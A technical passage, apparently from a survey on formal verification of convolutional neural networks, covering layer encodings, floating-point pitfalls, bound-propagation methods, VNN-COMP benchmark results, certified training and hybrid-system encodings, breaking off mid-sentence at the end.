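Convolutional networks usually contain other layers that shrink or rescale the channels. Average pooling replaces each small window of pixels with its mean. This is also an affine map, and for 2×2 windows each row of its matrix contains four entries of 1/4.

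Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window and is not affine. An affine map that sends zero to zero preserves sums. Max pooling sends zero to zero, but the windows (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have maximum 1, and their sum, (1, 1), has maximum 1 rather than 2. A verifier that can handle ReLU can also handle max pooling, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). A 2×2 window takes three such steps.

Batch normalisation replaces each value x in a channel with

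γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + η) + β

where γ and β are learned numbers and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch of images. The output for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, and the layer is not affine. At inference time, when the finished network runs, μ and σ² are stored constants and the layer is affine. Engineers often merge it into the convolution before it. With a = γ/√(σ² + η), the merged layer has the weights a·w and the bias a(b − μ) + β.

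### One definition for running and proving

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents TorchLean, a library for Lean that defines each layer once and uses that definition both to run the network and to prove theorems about it. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

The PyTorch library, whose interface TorchLean imitates, detects mismatched array shapes only when a program runs, and sometimes misses them because it silently stretches one array to fit another. In TorchLean, an array's shape is part of its type. The type of a batch of images, for example, includes the number of images, channels, rows and columns. If a program passes eight numbers to a layer that takes ten, Lean rejects the program before it runs.

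TorchLean represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations. A convolution node records the channel counts, kernel size, stride and padding. The graph denotes the function computed by evaluating its nodes in order, using exact reals, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. Execution and proof can thus start from the same graph. George and colleagues use the matrix view of convolution, treating the layer as a linear operator, and prove that the rule for computing its gradients is the transpose of that operator. They have no such proof for max or average pooling.

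TorchLean does not cover everything between the graph and the hardware:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Translation from program to graph | Proved for a limited class of programs |
| Bounds computed by outside solvers | Checked in Lean before use |
| Code for graphics cards | Tested or assumed correct |
| Agreement between Lean's 32-bit arithmetic and the hardware | Assumed |

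The published robustness results are modest and do not involve convolution layers. The Lean checker certified 318 of 360 test images for a linear classifier of 8×8 digit images. On a set of 30 robustness questions about fully connected networks, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, TorchLean's own methods settled six, and an outside solver found bounds for 13. Exact modelling of floating-point arithmetic is slow. One stage of a search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with Lean's explicit model of 32-bit numbers.

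Earlier work in other proof assistants covered smaller parts of this chain. Brucker and Stell (2023), cited by George and colleagues, built tools in Isabelle for importing trained feedforward classifiers and proving properties of them. In Coq, since renamed Rocq, Aleksandrov and Völlinger formalised piecewise affine activation functions such as ReLU in 2023, and in 2025 they and Gummersbach presented a verified converter that imports networks into Coq. These projects start from a finished network, whereas TorchLean also covers training and execution. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) uses Rocq to formalise the logics that turn a specification into a training objective, rather than network layers.

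### A correct proof about the wrong network

Most verification tools read an exported file, usually in ONNX, rather than the program that defines the network, and the export can change the function. Some exporters run the network once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. Suppose the braking network's code brightens an image if it is too dark. If the engineer exports the network with a daylight image, the file may lack the brightening step, and a proof about the file then does not apply to driving at night. The export can also change the function if the network is in training mode, with batch normalisation still using the statistics of the current batch. ONNX also has several versions of its operator definitions, so the meaning of a file depends on the version it declares.

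Padding can be wrong without changing any shape. A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 turns a 56×56 channel into a 28×28 one whether the library adds a one-pixel border of zeros on all four sides or only at the bottom and right. The two layers have the same weights, but their windows are one pixel apart vertically and horizontally. Typed shapes would not reveal the difference, so the conversion has to record the padding correctly.

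Preprocessing raises a similar problem. Suppose the car's software takes each pixel value x, which lies between 0 and 1, and rescales it to (x − 0.5)/0.25 before the first layer. Zero padding after this step acts like a mid-grey border around the image, and zero padding before it acts like a black one. An engineer who merges the rescaling into the first convolution, so that the verifier can work with raw pixels, changes the outputs near the edges unless the padding changes too.

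George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for the wrong padding convention certifies a different computation from the intended one. They describe such mismatches but don't measure how common they are. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report a related figure in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, for which they translated ONNX networks into C programs. Verifiers had found counterexamples in the original networks for 208 of the specifications, and for two of these, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. The networks were small and fully connected, so this is weak evidence about export errors in large vision networks.

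### Rounding and the order of addition

Even a perfect export does not specify how the computer does the arithmetic. Most networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and the rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose the 2×2 kernel of ones lies over the values 16,777,216, 1, 1 and 0. The exact sum is 16,777,218. But 16,777,217 has no 32-bit floating-point representation, so a computer that adds from left to right rounds back to 16,777,216 after adding each 1. A computer that adds from right to left first gets 2, then the correct total.

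According to Manino and colleagues, the ONNX format does not prescribe the order of operations, so choosing a floating-point type in VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't by itself determine a network's output. The order can vary between runs on the same machine, for example because of how the system schedules parallel work. *TAO* (2025) mentions FPRev, a measurement tool that can determine which order a given system uses. A verifier would need this order to model the system exactly.

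Theorists can also work without real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) treats a network as a function from floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers. Such a network can at best match a rounded version of the function its designer intended.

### Counterexamples to verified robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can overturn a verdict of "robust". They trained two small networks, each with two convolution layers, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They then used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete on paper but computes in floating point itself. From each data set they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had found robust, and they attacked each one in three steps:

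1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just called it robust. Darkening it by a further factor of less than 10⁻⁷ would have changed the verdict.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the permitted neighbourhood that came closest to a wrong label.
3. They changed small patches of that image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and kept the changes that brought it closer to a wrong label.

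They repeated the attack on five implementations of the same convolution layers, all included in PyTorch. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced an image that MIPVerify had ruled out.

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
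| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and the attack succeeded most often against it.

These images are artificial, because Jia and Rinard darkened each one to the exact point where the verdict changes. A camera would rarely record such an image by chance, but the verdict was supposed to hold for every image in the neighbourhood. Over-approximation gives some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for them. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce one by designing a network for the purpose.

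Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger neighbourhood than necessary, say ε = 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, is not a reliable safeguard against rounding error, because the error may be larger than the difference between the two, especially if an attacker can choose the weights. They propose restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough compared with the possible error, the software can remove the error completely by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value.

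### Backdoors in the rounding

George and colleagues also cite Szász and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a verifier's soundness for the real-valued model does not automatically carry over to the deployed network. An attacker could exploit this gap. A neuron that computes 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 should output 2, but outputs 0 on a computer that adds from left to right. If later weights make the label depend on this value, the network has a backdoor that is active only on some machines, and a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect it. In slides from February, the car-parts maker Continental (2026) announced a verifier that accounts for the order of addition and can bound the effect of such backdoors. The publication was still in preparation.

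In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much rounding affects robustness certificates for ordinary and manipulated networks. The certificates rely on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the image changes. If the gap at an image exceeds L·ε, no image within distance ε can have a different label. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that does this check in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

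For three normally trained networks, Murray searched around every certified test image at the usual values of ε and found no false certificates. Searches from artificially constructed images found some, but only for ε below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. These two changes almost cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were now false. The same manipulation produced 370 false certificates for the CIFAR-10 network, 7.9 per cent of the total. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss counterexamples.

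Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate many certificates at ordinary values of ε for a company that trains its own network, but it is a serious concern for one that buys a network from a supplier and relies on a certificate to detect tampering. Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding by also bounding how far it can move the outputs anywhere in the neighbourhood, and it rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. Murray proved the underlying theory in Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program and handles only fully connected networks.

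### Verifying the code itself

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that runs. Software verifiers already search C code for counterexamples, accounting for its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for each program in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. About half were safe.

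One of the unsafe programs computes SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU. SoftSign never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

With 15 minutes per program, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases on average, a wrong one in 3 per cent, and none in the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 errors that did not exist. ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 162, of the tools that gave no wrong ones.

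The tools did best on single layers, including one-dimensional convolution, batch normalisation and pooling, with an average of 42 per cent correct, but these layers had only two to ten inputs. On complete networks the average was below 10 per cent in every category, and no tool gave a verdict on any of the 35 programs in one set taken from the neural-network verification competition. The 2026 version of ESBMC solved 114 programs, down from 162 for the 2024 version, and still made no mistakes. Convolutional networks for real cameras are far too large for these tools, and the verifiers that can handle larger networks mostly assume exact arithmetic.

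## Computing what a convolutional network can output

A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can cover every image in the input set by computing with sets instead of individual images. It starts with a description of the input set, computes the set of outputs the first layer can produce from it, and repeats this for each later layer. If the final set contains no unacceptable output, the specification holds. The main methods differ in how they describe a set, and more exact descriptions usually take more memory and time.

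### Intervals

The simplest description gives each value a centre c and a radius r, and the value lies between c − r and c + r. For a weighted sum, the new centre is the weighted sum of the old centres plus the bias. The new radius is Σ|w|·r, because the sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Software can therefore handle a convolution layer by running it twice, once on the centres with the ordinary weights and bias, and once on the radii with the absolute values of the weights and no bias.

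Take the 3×3 image and the 2×2 kernel of ones from the previous section, and let each pixel vary by ±0.1. Each output then varies by ±0.4, which is exact. Errors appear when a later layer combines several outputs. The first two are

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅ and y₂ = x₂ + x₃ + x₅ + x₆

Interval arithmetic adds the two radii, which gives a range of ±0.8 for the variation in y₁ − y₂. The difference actually varies by only ±0.4, because x₂ and x₅ occur in both outputs and cancel, leaving x₁ + x₄ − x₃ − x₆. The intervals include the case where y₁ is at its highest and y₂ is at its lowest, which no image produces. Such errors are common in convolution layers because neighbouring windows overlap. With 3×3 kernels and stride 1, two horizontally adjacent windows share six of their nine pixels.

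### Zonotopes and ImageStars

A zonotope records which values vary together. It is the set of all

x = c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₙgₙ, with every α between −1 and 1

The fixed vectors g are called generators. In the example, each pixel has its own factor, so xᵢ = cᵢ + 0.1αᵢ. The difference y₁ − y₂ then varies by 0.1(α₁ + α₄ − α₃ − α₆), which gives the correct range of ±0.4.

An affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For a convolution layer, c and each generator are images. The software applies the layer to c as usual and to each generator without the bias. The memory and computing time needed depend on the number of generators. If all 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 image vary independently, the input zonotope needs 150,528 generators with 150,528 entries each, or about 90 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. The blurred images that Brückner and Lomuscio verified depend on a single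 strength z, so they need only one generator.

An ImageStar has the same form as a zonotope of images, but its factors can be constrained by any set of linear inequalities. A verifier can therefore cut the set, for example by keeping only the images with y₁ ≥ 0, even though the result is generally not a zonotope. But finding the range of a single value requires solving a linear program, whereas for a zonotope it only requires adding up the absolute values of the generator entries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two tools, nnenum and NNV, that use ImageStars for convolution layers.

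### Enclosing a ReLU

ReLU needs more care because it is not affine. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l and u. If both are positive, ReLU changes nothing, and if both are negative, the output is zero. Such a neuron is called stable and causes no error. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to enclose the bent graph of y = ReLU(x) in a simpler shape. For l = −1 and u = 3, the usual choices are:

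| Enclosure | Conditions on y | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 | 12 |
| Zonotope | 0.75x ≤ y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 | 3 |
| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 | 1.5 |

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. In general, its upper edge is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). A zonotope cannot represent the triangle, so it uses the wider band and adds one generator for each unstable neuron. An ImageStar can represent the triangle with one new factor and three inequalities.

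All three shapes shrink as the range of x narrows, so loose bounds in an early layer make them larger. Loose bounds also make more neurons unstable in later layers.

### Working backwards from the output

CROWN, a widely used method, works backward from the output. It takes the quantity that the specification restricts, such as the gap between two class scores, and finds a linear function of the last hidden layer that is never larger than this quantity. It then replaces that layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, and repeats this step until the function depends only on the pixels. The minimum of a linear function over a box of pixel values is easy to compute.

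CROWN bounds each unstable neuron's output between two lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y = ax, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose every pixel in the example is 0.5 ± 0.1 and the layer has a bias of −1.8. Both y₁ and y₂ then range from −0.2 to 0.6, so both neurons are unstable. Suppose also that the next layer computes z = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂). To bound z from below, CROWN uses the lower line for the first term and the upper line for the second:

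z ≥ a·y₁ − (0.75·y₂ + 0.15)

Writing y₁ and y₂ in terms of pixels and taking the minimum gives −0.5 for a = 1. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to improve the bound. Here the best slope is a = 0.75, which gives −0.45.

| Method | Lower bound on z |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.6 |
| CROWN with slope 1 | −0.5 |
| CROWN with the best slope, or zonotopes | −0.45 |
| Exact minimum | −0.4 |

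The backward step through a convolution layer is the same operation that computes gradients during training, so it runs efficiently on graphics cards. A classifier with ten classes needs bounds on only nine score gaps, however many pixels vary. But CROWN also needs the range of every hidden neuron to draw the lines that bound its activation function, and computing those ranges accurately takes further backward passes. In large networks, computing the ranges is often the slowest part.

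### Max pooling

Max pooling over a 2×2 window amounts to three ReLU steps, which a verifier can enclose in the same way, though it can often skip some of them. Suppose the four values in a window lie in the ranges 0.2 to 0.6, 0.1 to 0.3, 0 to 0.1 and 0 to 0.2. The last two can never exceed the first, so the maximum depends only on the first two, and the verifier needs one unstable ReLU instead of three steps. If one pixel's lowest possible value is at least the highest possible value of all the others, the maximum is that pixel and the step is exact.

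### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope has ordinary factors, which range from −1 to 1, and binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1. Linear equations connect the two kinds. One binary factor per unstable neuron is enough to describe ReLU exactly, since it selects either the flat or the sloping part of the graph. In the example, a hybrid zonotope therefore gives the true minimum of −0.4.

The description of a hybrid zonotope grows only moderately with each neuron, but the set it describes can have about a billion pieces with just 30 binary factors. Checking whether the set contains an unacceptable output is an integer programming problem, so the hard part of the computation comes at the end. Researchers extended hybrid zonotopes to convolutional networks in 2025. A user can trade accuracy for speed by describing only some neurons exactly and enclosing the others in triangles, which need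 no binary factor.

### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification in the example is z > −0.42. The best linear lower bound on z is −0.45, which is too loose to prove it, so the verdict is still "unknown". The verifier can prove the specification by treating the two signs of y₂ separately. If y₂ is negative, ReLU(y₂) is zero and z is at least 0. If y₂ is zero or positive, ReLU(y₂) equals y₂, and z ≥ y₁ − y₂ ≥ −0.4. The specification holds in both cases, so it holds for every image.

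Branch and bound repeats this step until nothing is left undecided. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard version as a loop over a queue, which at first contains only the original problem:

1. Take a problem from the queue and compute a lower bound on how far the outputs stay from violating the specification.
2. If the bound is positive, this problem is solved.
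3. If it is negative, choose a neuron and add two new problems to the queue, one for each sign of the neuron's input.
4. If the queue is empty, the specification holds.

Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a negative bound corresponds to a real counterexample. The method is therefore complete, but with K unstable neurons it may have to solve 2ᴷ problems. The number it actually solves depends heavily on which neuron it splits first. Tools usually begin with an attack, which changes the image step by step in the direction that most reduces the score gap. If the attack finds a counterexample, the tool can skip the remaining steps.

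Many recent methods are designed to solve fewer of these subproblems. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound nearly always improves as the splits accumulate. They split several neurons at once, increase the number until the bound is positive, and then search backwards for the point where it first became positive. On 500 problems with small images, this reduced the average running time by 17 to 30 per cent, depending on the network. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses the linear bounds to remove parts of the input set before splitting further. The α,β-CROWN tool includes this method.

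A verifier can also split the inputs, for instance by halving the range of one input. This works well for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. It is infeasible for a small colour image with 3,072 values, because halving every range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. For images, tools mostly split neurons instead, unless the specification has only a few parameters, such as a blur strength.

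### Integer programming and SMT

Another option is to give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. For an unstable neuron with input x between l and u, a mixed-integer program introduces a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, these constraints force y = x, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle. The solver starts from this relaxation and branches on δ, so integer programming is also a form of branch and bound. Tighter values of l and u make the relaxation tighter and the search shorter, so α,β-CROWN computes these bounds with its own method before passing smaller networks to an integer-programming solver.

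Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. They treat each neuron as a choice between "x ≥ 0 and y = x" and "x < 0 and y = 0". Their main advantage is that they learn from failed branches. For example, if a solver finds that neurons 5 and 12 can't both be active in any counterexample, it records this as a rule and never tries that combination again. NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, combines this learning with the kind of bounds described above.

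### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one of these problems would give fast algorithms for all of them.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

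1 − ReLU(r − p − q)

is 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network can add up such expressions, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which could produce false solutions. To rule these out, a second output sums p − ReLU(2p − 1) over all variables p. This expression is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The specification is that the first output never reaches the number of clauses while the second is zero. This specification has a counterexample exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A counterexample is easy to check if we know the sign of each neuron, because only linear inequalities remain.

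NP-completeness is a worst-case result. Real networks can be much easier to analyze, especially when the input set is so small that few neurons can change sign. The practical limits of tools therefore have to be found by experiment.

### What the tools can decide

The main evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each test instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Tool developers can propose benchmarks and adjust their tools to them, and the team behind α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, proposed several of the vision benchmarks.

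In July 2026, 13 tools took part in the competition. The main track had 3,373 instances, many of them unrelated to images, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them correctly. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool, which only runs an attack followed by CROWN, settled 1,551 instances, so nearly half needed no branch and bound.

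The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on vision network benchmarks, according to Ladner and colleagues. The third column gives the number of input values that may vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
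| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| YOLO, object detection | not stated | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |

The parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool proved every VGG-16 instance and left 77 transformer instances open. In some VGG-16 instances only a single pixel varies, so most neurons are stable. The time limit also averaged about 20 minutes per instance for VGG-16, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The transformer benchmark also excludes instances that a simple CROWN-like method could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The VGG-16 result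 shows that current tools can handle a network of that size, but not that they can prove robustness to changes in a whole photograph in general.

The transformer instances allow each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. These networks have two or three layers of attention, the operation that lets every part of the image influence every other. They classify about 60 per cent of test images correctly, and are much smaller and less accurate than the transformers in commercial vision systems.

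MetaRoom concerns camera movement, which is closer to what happens on a vehicle, but its movements are tiny. One example is a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, while the braking car moves a metre between images, 100,000 times as far. The designers computed the range of values each pixel takes during the movement, and the specification lets all pixels vary independently within those ranges.

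The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to −1 and 1 and use a step function instead of ReLU. The permitted changes range from 1 to 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. No tool proved any instance robust in 2025 or 2026, and most instances have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN left nine instances unresolved in 2026, and these may or may not be robust.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows that networks computing the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. It uses existing networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing the same outputs. The two leading tools still settled all 120 instances, but Bright, which came seventh overall, settled only 82.

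The previous year, α,β-CROWN proved 100 instances on CIFAR-100, 137 on TinyImageNet, 125 on the vision transformers and 61 on YOLO, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Only the CIFAR-100 count changed much between the two years, and even that comparison is rough because the benchmark's images are randomly selected.

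### Detection and segmentation

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so its output condition is more complicated than a classifier's. The YOLO benchmark uses a reduced version of the YOLO detector. It divides the image into a 13×13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, 845 in total. After any permitted change to the image, the network must still detect the original object with enough confidence in at least one box. A counterexample must therefore make all the relevant boxes fail at once.

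This is a weak requirement for the braking car. It rules out a missed obstacle but not a false one, which could make the car brake for no reason. It also doesn't require the surviving box to be in the right place, and the distance estimate may depend on that. The specification applies only to the network's raw output. A complete detector then removes duplicate boxes, and a mistake in that step could still lose the obstacle.

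The 2026 competition also had a detection benchmark called CCTSDB-YOLO. Its input set has only two dimensions, and this small size again made the instances tractable. Four tools settled all 39, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Each pixel is a separate classification problem over the same input set, so a 52-by-52-pixel image gives 2,704 problems. A verifier can report the proportion of pixels whose class cannot change, but this proportion may be high even if the network can miss a distant pedestrian, who may cover only 20 pixels, less than one per cent of the image. A more useful specification would require most of the pixels on each pedestrian to keep their class. NNV can compute reachable sets for segmentation networks. For larger ones, it also offers a statistical method whose guarantees hold only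 with a certain probability.

### Wrong verdicts

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. Anyone can detect a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong proof is much harder to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

In the 2026 results for the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT received full marks, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

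A similar case occurred in 2025. NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as proved, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so at most 171 could hold. NNV's entry included the statistical method, which may explain the errors. Whether NNV lost points depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples, and they published results under two rules. NNV came first on this benchmark when a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly on the organisers' machine, and last when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding.

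Two benchmarks test the tools directly because their designers know the correct answers. SAT ReLU translates 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In 2025, all 50 of its instances had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but CORA reported 18 false proofs and NeuralSAT 12. Under the exact rule, both tools received points for these false proofs.

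Under the new rules for 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set. If its output violates the specification only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample can't invalidate another tool's proof. SoundnessBench also now has some instances without counterexamples, so a tool can't score well by always reporting a violation.

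In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. Agate, a new tool, had the highest count, 955, largely because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck's result is notable because an AI system wrote most of the tool, but it means only that no other entrant refuted its proofs.

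It would be safer for each tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Only the checker would then have to be correct, however complicated the verifier was. Both competition reports list such proofs as a long-term goal. For now, agreement between two tools is better evidence than one tool's result, although less so if both use the same library to compute their bounds.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

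Engineers can also make the network itself easier to verify. In certified training, the software computes bounds on the class scores over the whole neighbourhood of each training image. It then adjusts the weights so that the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible scores of the others. Training computes these bounds millions of times, so it typically uses intervals, which require the least computation. Interval bounds can be loose, but this matters less here because training also pushes the weights towards values for which they are fairly tight.

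The disadvantage is that a network trained only on interval bounds loses a lot of accuracy, so recent methods combine the bounds with ordinary training on attacked images. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way and then verified with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves robustness.

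| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

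Ordinary training reaches well over 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so certified training for changes of up to 8/255 lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and the tool can still prove robustness for only about a third of the images. This could be a bad trade for a car, because a network that misses more obstacles in unaltered images is more dangerous on most days, even if its correct answers are more stable.

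The unsettled cases also make it hard to compare networks. For ε = 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it would reach 74.61 per cent if all its unsettled images were robust, while the standard network could reach at most 72.62 per cent. The lower figure may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier more than those of the network. In 2026 the competition turned 60 cases from these networks into a benchmark, including 36 on which the verifier had taken more than 100 seconds or run out of time. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and no other tool settled more than 33.

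## Encoding the network and the sensor as a hybrid system

The methods above bound what a network can output for one set of images. A closed-loop proof must also cover the vehicle's motion between outputs. That motion usually follows nonlinear differential equations, which the integer-programming and SMT encodings of networks cannot express. Tools for hybrid automata can handle such equations but don't accept neural networks as input, so Verisig (Ivanov et al., 2018) turns the network into a hybrid automaton.

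### A neuron as a differential equation

Verisig needs a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1. The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its value: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Let x be a neuron's weighted input, including the bias, and let t be an artificial time. The function g(t) = σ(tx) then satisfies

g(0) = 1/2, g′ = x·g(1 − g), g(1) = σ(x)

A tool can therefore compute the neuron's output by starting at 1/2 and following the differential equation for one unit of time.

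If a neuron with weights 0.3 and 0.2 and bias 0.1 receives inputs 2 and 1, then x = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The value g starts at 0.5 with slope 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, reaches 0.611 at t = 0.5, and ends at σ(0.9) = 0.711. If the first input can be anything from 2 to 3 and the second anything from 1 to 2, x ranges from 0.9 to 1.4. The equation then has one solution for each x in this range, and these solutions all start at 0.5 and end between 0.711 and 0.802.

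All neurons in a layer run in parallel in one mode. Each neuron has two variables, g and its weighted input x, and x stays constant during the mode. When the clock reaches 1, the automaton jumps to the next layer's mode. The reset computes the new weighted inputs from the old values of g, then sets every g back to 1/2 and the clock to 0. A network with L layers of up to N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output. Ivanov and colleagues proved that this automaton reaches exactly the outputs the network can produce, so the encoding adds no error. Tanh works the same way, with g′ = x(1 − g²) and g(0) = 0.

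In the closed loop, the plant's automaton supplies the measurements, the network's modes run, and the plant continues with the new command. The network modes' unit of time is artificial, so the vehicle has to stand still in the model while they run.

### Taylor models and flowpipes

Verisig uses an analyser called Flow*, which covers the system's possible motion with a flowpipe. This is a chain of sets, each containing every state that the system can be in during one short time step. Flow* describes each set by a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For the neuron above, with x between 0.9 and 1.4, one Taylor model for the whole unit of time is

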